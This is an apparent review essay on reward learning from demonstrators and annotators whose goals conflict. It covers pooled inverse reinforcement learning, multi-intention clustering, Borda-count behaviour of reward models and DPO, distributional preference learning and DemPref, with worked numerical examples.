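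The researchers measure regret, the total reward lost during learning by trying policies that are worse than the best one. After T comparisons, with high probability, regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\left(1+\frac{T}{n}\right)} + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}$$

ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. Here γ_min is the probability of the rarest situation and action in the expert's behaviour. With 100 comparisons, increasing the demonstrations from 100 to 10,000 makes the first term about eight times smaller and the second ten times smaller. Rare but necessary actions make the bound weaker, because the learner needs more demonstrations to see them.

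BRIDGE had lower regret than cloning alone or comparisons alone in four simulated tasks, with 20 runs each. These results show that demonstrations can make learning from comparisons more efficient. Macuglia and colleagues didn't compare BRIDGE with a joint method, so the results don't show whether sequential training is better than joint training.

The proof assumes that the expert's policy is the best one under the annotators' reward. As the number of demonstrations grows, the bound on regret approaches zero because the learner can copy the expert. If the expert's goals differ from the annotators', more demonstrations narrow the search around the wrong policy and can exclude the one the annotators want. Joint training doesn't remove this problem, because LEOPARD, AILP and AIHF also fit a single reward to everyone's data.

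## What reward does a learner infer when demonstrators want different things?

Whether fitting a single reward to everybody's demonstrations does any harm depends on why the demonstrations differ.

Experts who share a goal may differ because they make mistakes. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) treats everyone's behaviour as a mixture of the same two components, one optimal and one suboptimal, so people differ only in skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does not assume that any demonstrator is optimal. Pooling demonstrations helps if the mistakes are random, because they average out as demonstrations accumulate.

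Experts may also share a goal but reach it by different means. One driver passes a parked lorry on the left and another on the right, and neither minds which side the other takes.

Sometimes demonstrators' goals conflict. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) uses recordings of several driving styles, including one that avoids every collision and one that hits every car. A method that attributes all differences to skill would have to treat at least one of these drivers as incompetent.

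### Pooling averages the features

Maximum-entropy IRL has no way to represent these distinctions. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, w · Φ(τ), and the engineer pools the demonstrations. Their average log-probability is

$$L(w) = w \cdot \bar{\Phi} - \log \sum_{\tau} \exp(w \cdot \Phi(\tau))$$

where Φ̄ is the average of the features over all the demonstrations. The sum doesn't depend on the data, so the demonstrations affect the result only through Φ̄. At the best weights, the slope of L is zero, which happens when the model's expected features equal Φ̄. Two sets of demonstrations with the same average therefore produce the same reward, even if one set comes from a single person and the other from people with opposite aims.

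Each expert's influence on Φ̄ is proportional to the number of demonstrations they recorded. The strength of their preferences matters less than one might expect, because the method averages behaviour rather than rewards. Suppose one expert prefers left to right by 4 points and another prefers right to left by 1. Under the noisy-choice formula, the first goes left 98% of the time and the second 27%. If they record equal numbers of demonstrations, 63% of the pooled demonstrations go left. The fitted reward then favours left by 0.5 points, although the experts' preferences average 1.5 points in favour of left.

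With several experts, feature matching guarantees each of them only what they would get, on average, from a demonstration picked at random from the pool. An expert whose goals differ from everyone else's may value that very little.

An average reward can be good enough for predicting what a group does. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one "collective" reward to the trips of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The most probable routes under this reward covered 79% of the distance of new trips, compared with 72% for a model based on travel times. These figures don't show how much of the remaining error came from differences in drivers' preferences.

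### Left, right or into the obstacle

Averaging can go badly wrong even when nobody's goals conflict. For example, a vehicle approaching an obstacle can be in one of three positions: −1 (passing on the left), 0 (hitting the obstacle) or +1 (passing on the right). Half of the experts pass on the left and half on the right, so their average position is 0, which hits the obstacle even though none of them did.

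If the reward is a single weight w multiplied by the position, the model's probabilities for the three positions are proportional to exp(−w), 1 and exp(w). The average demonstrated position is 0, and the model's expected position matches it only when w = 0. All three positions therefore get the same reward, and the model assigns a collision a probability of one third. A policy can maximise this reward and still hit the obstacle.

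The reward is arguably worse when the experts split unevenly. If three quarters of them pass on the right, the average position is 0.5 and the fitted weight is 0.83, so a collision scores higher than passing on the left. The policy will pass on the right and appear to have learned the task, but if roadworks close that side, it will favor hitting the obstacle over passing on the left. More demonstrations in the same proportions wouldn't help, because any linear function of position gives the middle a score between those of the two ends. The matching guarantee doesn't apply either, since the experts' real reward isn't linear in position.

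If each position instead has its own free reward, the model has three yes-or-no features, and matching their averages means matching how often each position occurs. Both passes score highly, and the reward for a collision keeps falling throughout training because no demonstration contains one. In practice, engineers limit this fall with regularisation. The table uses a value of −5 for the collision reward, at which the model gives a collision a probability of at most 0.5%.

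| Experts | Form of the reward | Left | Collision | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | One weight on position | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter left, the rest right | One weight on position | −0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Half left, half right | Free for each position | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| A quarter left, the rest right | Free for each position | −1.1 | −5 | 0 |

Adding one feature to the reward, the square of the position, is enough to separate the passes from the collision. So when experts differ only in their means, a more flexible reward can solve the problem, and a neural network normally provides that flexibility.

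A policy trained on two different manoeuvres still has to carry out one of them from start to finish. In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) trained a simulated car on 80 demonstrations of overtaking, some on the left and some on the right. With generative adversarial imitation learning, the car overtook on the right and then swung suddenly to the left, seemingly combining the two manoeuvres. The researchers attribute this to the discriminator judging one step at a time. The policy can then imitate most of the individual steps without reproducing any complete demonstration. A rigid reward wasn't the cause, because the discriminator is a neural network.

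Their own method gives the policy a random code at the start of each drive. Another network predicts the code from the car's behaviour, and the policy earns extra reward when the code is easy to predict, which encourages it to drive differently under each code. After training, the policy overtook on the left under one code and on the right under the other. The prediction network also sorted 81.9% of the steps in the human demonstrations correctly without labels, compared with 55.4% for a standard clustering method and 50% for chance. But the researchers had specified in advance that there were two equally common behaviours.

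### Two neighbours and a delivery robot

Flexibility doesn't help in the same way when goals conflict. Suppose a delivery robot has to get past a fountain. Going left takes it under Ana's bedroom window, and going right takes it under Ben's. It can also take a detour, but then everyone loses 1 point because parcels arrive later. Ana and Ben each lose 4 points if the robot passes under their own window and none if it passes under the other's.

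If both neighbours always demonstrate their favourite route, Ana's demonstrations all go right and Ben's all go left. A single person who didn't care about the side would also go left and right equally often. Without names, the neighbours' combined demonstrations look the same as that person's, and a free reward gives both sides the same high score. Those scores are correct for the indifferent person, but they don't show that every delivery annoys either Ana or Ben.

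The problem remains when demonstrators choose noisily. Under the noisy-choice formula, each neighbour picks the favourite side 72% of the time, the detour 27% and the hated side 1%. In the pooled demonstrations, each side appears 37% of the time and the detour 27%. A reward that scores the detour about 0.3 points below either side fits these pooled figures perfectly. A robot that maximises this reward never takes the detour. If it picks a side at random, each neighbour loses 2 points on average, compared with 1 point if it took the detour.

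A single reward function can fit any pooled demonstrations if every trajectory can have its own reward. Setting each trajectory's reward to the logarithm of its frequency reproduces the data exactly, so a model with two conflicting experts can never fit better. More demonstrations only make the frequency estimates more precise. The learner can't distinguish one indifferent person from two people who want opposite things unless it has some information about who demonstrated what.

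The learner can get that information without a name if a single demonstration passes ten fountains, because the same person made all ten choices. Someone who doesn't care about the side and picks one at random each time would go left at all ten in only one in 1,024 demonstrations on average. Ben would do it nearly every time if all ten fountains had the same layout. This evidence counts only if the learner assumes that the total reward is the sum of the rewards at each fountain, because a reward for the whole route could favour staying on one side.

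Differences between experts can help a learner that knows who demonstrated what. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) studies experts who share a reward but act in different environments or give different weight to future rewards. One expert's policy determines the reward except for one unknown number in each of the S situations. Two experts leave 2S unknowns, but the same reward has to explain both policies, which gives one equation for every combination of situation and action. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2S − 1.

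This isn't always possible, because if part of the environment changes independently of everything else, as the weather may, no number of experts is enough. The theorem also needs a separate policy for each expert. Keeping the experts' records separate can reveal a conflict that pooling would hide, because if the policies are known exactly and the equations have no solution, the experts can't have been maximising the same reward in the way the theorem assumes.

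### Sorting demonstrations by intention

Researchers have long known that experts may have different rewards. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, remark that the usual assumption of a single reward is hard to meet in practice. Multi-intention IRL tries to sort unlabelled demonstrations into groups and learn a reward for each.

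Babeş-Vroman and colleagues do this with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. Using the current rewards, the learner calculates the probability that each demonstration belongs to each group.
2. It refits each group's reward, giving every demonstration a weight equal to its probability of belonging there.

The first test used a five-by-five grid with puddles. One expert always avoided the puddles and supplied five trajectories, while the other ignored them and supplied seven. The learner could use up to five groups, but it found only two distinct policies, and the extra groups duplicated them. It gave one trajectory from the second expert a 30% probability of belonging to the first, which is reasonable because the route was consistent with either intention.

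In a highway driving test, one person imitated four drivers. "Safe" avoided collisions and stayed on the road, "Student" avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road, and "Demolition" and "Nasty" hit every car. The learner then saw a new recording of Student and had to drive the same way. Sorting the earlier recordings worked better than either treating them all as one expert's or ignoring them. This is direct evidence that pooling demonstrations with opposed goals does harm, although one person acting out four roles probably produces clearer differences than real drivers would.

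The learner chooses how to drive by averaging the groups' rewards, weighting each by the probability that the new recording came from that group. This makes sense when the learner is unsure which goal one person has. But if the recording is equally likely to come from Safe or Demolition, their opposite rewards for collisions can cancel out, as left and right did at the obstacle.

Sorting also requires the groups to behave differently enough. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) proved in *LiMIIRL* that grouping demonstrations by their features before learning gives nearly optimal rewards if the groups are far enough apart. Otherwise, the evidence for a second reward can be weak, as a recent experiment shows. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) mixed ten trajectories from a simulated expert who liked walking on grass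 with ten from one who liked rocks. Their method recovered a strong preference for the right terrain in each group when they set the number of groups to two.

They also compared fits with one and two rewards on 50 random datasets. The average log-probability of a trajectory was −203.732 with one reward and −203.699 with two. They describe this improvement as statistically significant, but it makes each trajectory only about 3% more probable. Over 20 trajectories, the log-probability rises by about 0.7, whereas it would have to rise by about 7 to justify the second reward under the Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for deciding whether to use a more complex model. An engineer who didn't already know there were two experts would probably have chosen the one-reward model. However, each fit ran for only ten rounds, and longer training might have separated the models more.

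The method of Shah and colleagues also learns which squares are off limits from the places neither expert enters. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that neither expert had happened to visit. When all the experts avoid something, as with the collision at the obstacle, that is useful evidence that they agree, but only if they had some reason to go there.

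### How many intentions, and do they conflict?

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the number of groups is rarely known, and that choosing the wrong number can force different behaviours into one distorted reward or split one behaviour into several groups. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) infers the number by adding reward networks as the demonstrations require.

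Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of setting the wrong number of behaviours. They used five simulated robot tasks, with 100 demonstrations from each of three or six trained programs. One method they tested, Ess-InfoGAIL, builds on the same idea as InfoGAIL and needs the number in advance. For a hopping robot with three true behaviours, its groups matched the true ones perfectly (a score of 1.00) when the number was set to three. The score fell to 0.58 with six and 0.42 with twelve.

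The proposed method first groups trajectories by how similar their movements are, then learns a reward for each group, so it doesn't need the number of groups in advance. It scored 1.00 on three of the five tasks, including the hopping robot, and 0.84 and 0.78 on the others.

The 0.84 came from a robot arm that reached for six targets. The method found twelve groups because the arm reached each target with its elbow sometimes up and sometimes down. The groups reflect real differences in how the arm moved, but the true reward depends only on how close the fingertip is to the target. Each learned reward penalised the elbow position that its group didn't use. The learned rewards' average distance from the true reward was 0.71, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six groups. When Mone and colleagues combined the rewards by taking the highest score, the distance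 fell to 0.54.

Combining the rewards was right here because the researchers knew that the elbow didn't matter. Doing the same with Ana's and Ben's rewards would give both sides of the fountain a high score and hide their disagreement again. To decide whether to combine two groups' rewards, the engineer needs to know whether people in one group would object to the other's behaviour, which the demonstrations don't directly show.

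## What does one reward model learn from annotators who disagree?

When comparing options, an annotator can object to a behaviour directly by choosing the alternative. If Ana and Ben compared the delivery robot's routes instead of demonstrating their favourites, each would usually choose the detour over the route under their own window. But a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons still has to give each option one score.

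Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count here is the average rate at which it beats the other options when a random annotator answers.

### How pooled comparisons become a vote

Suppose a chatbot can give three answers to a prompt. Sixty percent of the annotators rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. They see every pair equally often and always answer according to their ranking. A then beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, for an average win rate of 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. C beats A 40% of the time and never beats B, for an average of 20%. The reward model therefore puts B first, although 60% of the annotators prefer A to B.

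The reason resembles the feature matching in maximum-entropy IRL. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the slope is zero for every option's reward, which gives

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r(a) - r(b)) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a \succ b)$$

where p(a ≻ b) is the share of answers that favour a over b. Each option's predicted average win rate must equal its real one. Since a higher reward means a higher predicted win rate, sorting the options by reward also sorts them by their real win rates.

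With A's reward fixed at 0, the best fit gives B 0.31 and C −1.24. The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but B wins only 40%. It balances this overestimate with an underestimate against C, predicting that B wins 82% of the time when B always wins.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, drawn uniformly from all pairs, and a reward model that can give every option any score. It also assumes that each answer counts separately. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, describe the common practice of replacing split votes with the majority's choice, which breaks this last assumption. In the example, the data would then show A beating B and C every time, with no record of the 40% who rank A last, and the model would put A first.

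### The choice of questions changes the ranking

The ranking can also change without any annotator changing their mind. In the next table, annotators compare A with B more often, and the remaining comparisons are split equally between the other two pairs. Each option's win rate counts only the comparisons that include it.

| Questions about A and B | A's win rate | B's win rate | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
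|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |
| One half | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | −1.39 |
| Four fifths | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0 | −0.29 | −1.53 |

B leads only because it always beats C. Once more than half of the questions compare A and B, B's wins over C count for too little to keep it ahead, and A comes first. An engineer could easily cause this by accident, because annotators will rarely see C if the policy rarely produces it.

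Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO has the same weakness, because its implied reward also ranks answers by Borda count. In one of their examples, with three answers and two equally common types of annotator, raising one answer's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. More data can't correct this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

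Annotators can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, and each pair were compared equally often, B's average win rate would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and A would win with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this incentive, which is well known in voting theory, but they don't test whether annotators act on it.

The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head, as A does here. It also cites Dai and Fleisig's point that the voting analogy is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model chooses from a vast number of related answers, and the data change as the model does.

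B could still be the right winner, because no annotator ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. Whether A or B would serve the annotators better depends on how strong their preferences are.

### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model ranks options by their average value to the annotators if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Random mistakes of similar size meet this condition, but conflicting goals generally don't, because they make some options far more divisive than others.

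One of their examples has three options. Option A is worth 10 points to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, option B is worth 3 points to 90% and 1 point to the rest, and option C is worth 2 points to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair a majority prefers the option with the higher average. Yet the reward model ranks B highest, because B has the highest average win rate, 0.65 against 0.6 for A.

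No other way of fitting a reward to these data can always recover the averages. Suppose half of the annotators gain 3 points from an answer and half lose 1, compared with an alternative worth 0 to everyone. The answer is worth 1 point on average. If half gain 1 and half lose 3, it is worth −1 on average. If annotators always choose the option they prefer, half choose the answer in both cases, so the data are identical. Shirali and colleagues show that the averages still can't always be recovered when annotators choose noisily, as long as the learner doesn't know who made which choice.

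Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have well-off families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention a grant for low-income students. A few users need that information badly. The reward model learns to score answers by how many people prefer them, so it favors answers that leave the grant out.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

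Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each option a probability distribution over rewards instead of one score. In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each option, and the predicted preference is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A categorical version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced reward values. The spread is meant to represent disagreement between annotators, so it should remain even with unlimited data.

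In the three-answer example, this model can fit the comparisons almost exactly by giving A a slightly higher mean than B and a much larger spread. The engineer can then rank answers by mean, which puts A first, or by a low percentile, which penalises divisive answers and puts B first. An ordinary reward model doesn't allow this choice. Fang and colleagues point out that it can represent disagreement only by narrowing the gap between two rewards, which is also how it represents two equally good answers.

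The main test used Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. In half of its comparisons, annotators chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models with 7 billion parameters on this data without indicating which standard applied to each comparison. They then used the models to score 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The jailbreak rate in the table is how often the model scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often it gave the higher score to the answer annotators chose for ordinary requests.

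| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, low percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, low percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

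The ordinary model trained on both kinds of data ended up between the two standards. DPL by itself slightly raised the jailbreak rate, but ranking answers by the first percentile of their predicted rewards lowered it. In the categorical version, this ranking cut harmful choices from 60 to 25 without changing helpfulness accuracy. The ordinary model made 47 harmful choices, but its helpfulness accuracy was two points higher.

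The conflict in this experiment was partly artificial. In the original data, most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, so a reward model could predict from the prompt which standard applied. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. The results therefore show what happens when two standards apply to the same prompts, but not how often such conflicts occur in real data.

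Ranking by a low percentile is also a poor default for some disagreements. Harmful answers are divisive, but so is the information about grants, which mildly annoys the majority and greatly benefits a few. A low percentile would count the annoyance and ignore the benefit.

DPL can also estimate how much of the variation in reward its inputs explain. In the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the mixture. In the categorical version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The mixture has the lowest value in each version, but 0.53 is the value for the mixture in the first version and for the harmlessness data alone in the second. An engineer would therefore need a similar dataset without the conflict to interpret a given value.

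Fang and colleagues identify a related problem with the mean-and-variance version. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the size of the spread. The ranking stays the same, even when it is based on a low percentile, but the spread is hard to interpret.

Fang and colleagues address this by adding two labels for each answer, showing whether its reward clears a low bar and a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 1, an answer that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it clears the low bar only 69% of the time and the high bar still 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. They report better results than existing methods on four datasets with split votes. But they generated the extra labels from other reward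 models and AI judges, so the estimated spread may partly reflect those scorers instead of disagreement between people.

### How often annotators agree

Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. In *The Human Factor*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Páez Franco (2024) cites agreement rates of 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers and 72.6% among OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 samples and gives 60% to 75% for comparison.

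These rates alone don't show that people want different things. If everyone shared one goal and made independent mistakes, 72.6% agreement would mean that about 16% of answers were wrong, and 63% would mean about 25%.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. When they had originally found one answer only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases, or 59%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores each annotator gave to pairs of similar prompts in two datasets. The typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs in PRISM and about a third in PluriHarms. Some of these differences may have been justified, since the prompts were not identical.

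*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts disagreements in preference datasets into ten categories and attributes most disagreements to sources such as unclear tasks and differences in response style, rather than to simple noise. An annotator who likes short answers will keep choosing them, so collecting more comparisons won't average that preference away.

Published datasets can understate the disagreement because their creators remove it. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes dropping 15% of samples because the annotators couldn't agree. It reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the annotators were a small group of PhD students working from explicit written criteria, who would probably agree more than the general public. AI annotators make labels even more uniform. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other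 more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for people.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that, in initial experiments, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text formatting. Removing conflicting comparisons avoids this, but the resulting model represents only the preferences that remain.

### Do larger reward models cope better?

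Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models of about 1.4, 2.8 and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of five sets of comparisons. The sets covered summaries, answers based on web searches, general conversations, helpfulness and harmlessness. For each set, they compared the model trained on the mixture with the best result from a model trained on a single set.

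The smallest model was less accurate on all five sets when trained on the mixture. The largest model beat the best single-set result on three sets and lost less accuracy than the smaller models on helpfulness and harmlessness. A further model with 13 billion parameters was not significantly more accurate than the one with 7 billion.

Zeng and colleagues also measured calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, should be right about 80% of the time. Training on the mixture generally made calibration worse, even when accuracy held up. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, accuracy rose from 64.8% for the smallest model to 72.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy also grew, from 1.8 to 2.8 percentage points. The claim that larger models cope better is therefore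 well supported for accuracy but not for calibration.

To improve calibration, the researchers adjusted the weight of each dataset in every training batch. This halved the largest model's gap to 1.4 points while barely changing its accuracy. They then used each reward model to pick the best of four answers and fine-tuned a separate language model on its picks. GPT-4 judged the language model trained with the better-calibrated reward model to be better 45% of the time and worse 32% of the time, with the rest tied.

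The study has little bearing on people who disagree about the same answers. Its "diversified preferences" come from datasets with different tasks, so a larger model may succeed by recognising the task and applying the right standard, as the models did with HH-RLHF before the relabelling. When annotators give opposite answers to the same question, the prompt doesn't indicate which standard to apply. Extra capacity can't remove the problem, because the Borda theorem holds even when the reward model can give every option any score.

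### Reversing answers at random

Páez Franco tested the effect of conflict in simulations where a policy had to swing up a pendulum, land a spacecraft or make a two-legged robot walk. A program compared clips using the true reward, and Páez Franco then reversed each preference with a fixed probability of 0%, 25%, 40%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Each setting had three training runs.

At 25% conflict, performance was significantly worse in both of the harder tasks. In the pendulum task, it dropped significantly when the system asked about random clips, but not when it asked about the clips with the most uncertain reward estimates (p = 0.476). At 40%, performance was significantly worse in every case. Choosing uncertain clips didn't always help, because in the spacecraft task it worked better than random choice when there was no conflict but much worse when conflict was high.

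The thesis results don't fully support the abstract's claim that performance degrades rapidly with "even minimal conflicting feedback in simple environments". The lowest level tested was 25%, which is not minimal, and the only setting that tolerated it was in the simplest environment. By the earlier calculation, the agreement rate among InstructGPT's annotators would correspond to reversing about 16% of answers, which is below the lowest level tested.

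Random reversals are also a special kind of conflict. In anonymous data, reversing a quarter of the answers looks the same as having a quarter of annotators who want exactly the opposite of everyone else. In the three-answer example, the win rates of A, B and C would change from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.55, 0.6 and 0.35. The gaps shrink by half, but the order stays the same. With unlimited data and a flexible reward model, any reversal rate below 50% would leave the ranking intact. The losses at 25% and 40% probably reflect the difficulty of learning from a limited number of noisy answers. The experiment doesn't test what happens when two groups have partly compatible goals and the reward model learns a ranking that neither group holds.

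### Is the average the right target?

Some tasks need one policy for everyone. A chatbot may not know who is asking, and a shared standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste. Shirali and colleagues argue that such a policy should maximise the average of people's rewards.

Their argument starts from the arbitrary offset in each person's reward. Adding 10 points to all of Ana's rewards raises every option's average by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. But a rule that protects whoever is worst off could rank the options differently, because Ana would now seem better off than Ben. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards (plus a constant) avoids this problem. They choose equal weights because any others would need a strong justification.

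The usual training method maximises Borda count, which is a response's average win rate against the alternatives, rather than the average value annotators place on it. In one example, a third of annotators value a long summary at 4 points, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0, and the rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 points and medium ones only 1, but DPO narrowly ranks the medium summary first. When annotators choose noisily, its average win rate is 50.3%, against 49.8% for each of the others.

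Shirali and colleagues found a similar difference in real survey data. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. Shirali and colleagues used the responses to estimate rewards for each possible answer among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, while "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, even though it was only the second or third choice of each group. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed which one had the highest Borda count.

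Maximising the true average requires some information about who gave which answer. Even with that information, an annotator who chooses consistently counts for more than one who cares just as much but chooses less consistently, because the inferred reward gaps also reflect consistency.

The average also doesn't reflect how gains and losses are distributed. Suppose Ana lives alone on the left of the fountain and nine other people live on the right. Going left lowers Ana's reward by 4 points and doesn't affect the others, an average loss of 0.4 points. The detour lowers everyone's reward by 1 point. A robot that maximises the average reward will therefore go left, under Ana's window, on every delivery.

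## Why can comparisons fail to repair a reward pretrained on conflicting demonstrations?

Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, object to pretraining a reward model on demonstrations from experts who may have disagreed and relying on later comparisons to correct it. They write that the 2018 Atari system uses demonstrations to pretrain its reward model, "which does not account for conflicting demonstrations".

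Peschl and colleagues make this objection in one sentence of their review of related work, and they misdescribe the system built by Ibarz and colleagues, which pretrained the policy, not the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues also had only one demonstrator, so they didn't test conflicting experts. Peschl and colleagues didn't test the claim either, because the rival system in their experiments learned only from comparisons, without pretraining. The objection applies better to systems that do pretrain the reward, such as DemPref, where we can calculate the effect of a conflict.

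### Twenty demonstrations and one compromise

Suppose roadworks have closed the detour, so the delivery robot must pass the fountain either on the left, under Ana's window, or on the right, under Ben's. The reward has two features. The first is 1 if the route avoids Ana's window, and the second is 1 if it avoids Ben's, so going right has features (1, 0) and going left has (0, 1). Ana demonstrates going right ten times, and Ben demonstrates going left ten times. The engineer pools the demonstrations and sets their rationality coefficient, β_D, to 1.

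Ana's reward weights are (1, 0) and Ben's are (0, 1). An equal-weight compromise of the same length is (0.71, 0.71). The features of the twenty demonstrations add up to (10, 10), so DemPref's formula gives the compromise a value of exp(14.1) and gives Ana's and Ben's weights exp(10) each. Before anyone answers a comparison, the robot assigns the compromise 63 times the probability of either Ana's weights or Ben's.

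DemPref leaves out the denominator of the noisy-choice formula, which exaggerates the effect but doesn't cause it. If we restore the denominator for these two routes, the compromise gives every demonstration a probability of 50%, while Ana's weights give each of her own demonstrations 73% and each of Ben's 27%. Over all twenty demonstrations, the compromise is still 11 times as probable as Ana's weights.

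Suppose that only Ana answers comparisons. Each time she picks right, the odds of her weights over the compromise rise by a factor of 0.73/0.50, or 1.46. The table shows how many such answers make the two equally probable.

| | DemPref's formula | With the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds for the compromise | 63 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| Answers needed if Ana always picks right | 11 | 7 |
| Answers needed, roughly, if she picks right 73% of the time | 37 | 22 |
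| Answers needed with 100 demonstrations from each expert, if she always picks right | 110 | 64 |

The last row shows that collecting more demonstrations makes the compromise harder to dislodge.

If Ben answers as often as Ana, the comparisons strengthen the evidence for the compromise. A pair of answers, one for each side, has a probability of 25% under the compromise but only 20% under either neighbour's weights. After ten answers from each, the odds for the compromise rise to about 700 to 1 under DemPref's formula, or 120 to 1 with the denominator included. The robot becomes increasingly certain that it is working for a single, nonexistent person who cares equally about both windows.

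These numbers come from the formulas, and nobody has tested them in an experiment. Bıyık and colleagues measured the value of initial demonstrations using at most three, all from one simulated user. At their usual β_D of 0.02, the twenty demonstrations favour the compromise by only 1.09 to 1, and a single answer from Ana is enough to reverse that. Each expert would have to give 500 demonstrations to bring the odds back to 63 to 1. The problem is therefore serious only if the engineer trusts the demonstrations or has very many of them.

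A confident belief can also keep the robot from asking the question that would correct it. Suppose the only candidates are Ana's weights, Ben's weights and the compromise. If all three are equally likely, asking someone to choose between left and right has an information gain of 0.107 bits. After the twenty demonstrations, the same question has a gain of only 0.005 bits under DemPref's formula. With a penalty of 0.01 bits per question, the stopping rule would then prevent the robot from asking anything.

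The compromise isn't always a bad outcome. If the detour reopens, equal weights rank it first because it spares both neighbours (neither feature measures the delay). Whether comparisons need to repair the reward depends on which routes are available and who is entitled to decide.

### Automatic labels that contradict each other

In the Atari system, a conflict between experts would reach the reward model through the automatic labels, which mark demonstration clips as better than the policy's early clips. The effect of these labels depends on which experts the policy imitates. To simplify, suppose every clip shows the robot choosing a side of the fountain.

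If the policy goes left and right equally often, about 250 of the 1,000 automatic labels rank right above left, and another 250 rank left above right. The rest compare a route with itself. The contradictory labels cancel out, so they weaken an annotator's ranking but can't reverse it. If Ana answers the first 500 comparisons, about 250 of them show both routes, and she picks right every time. Right then wins about 500 of the 750 comparisons between the two routes, so its fitted reward is less than one point higher than left's, even though Ana was fully consistent.

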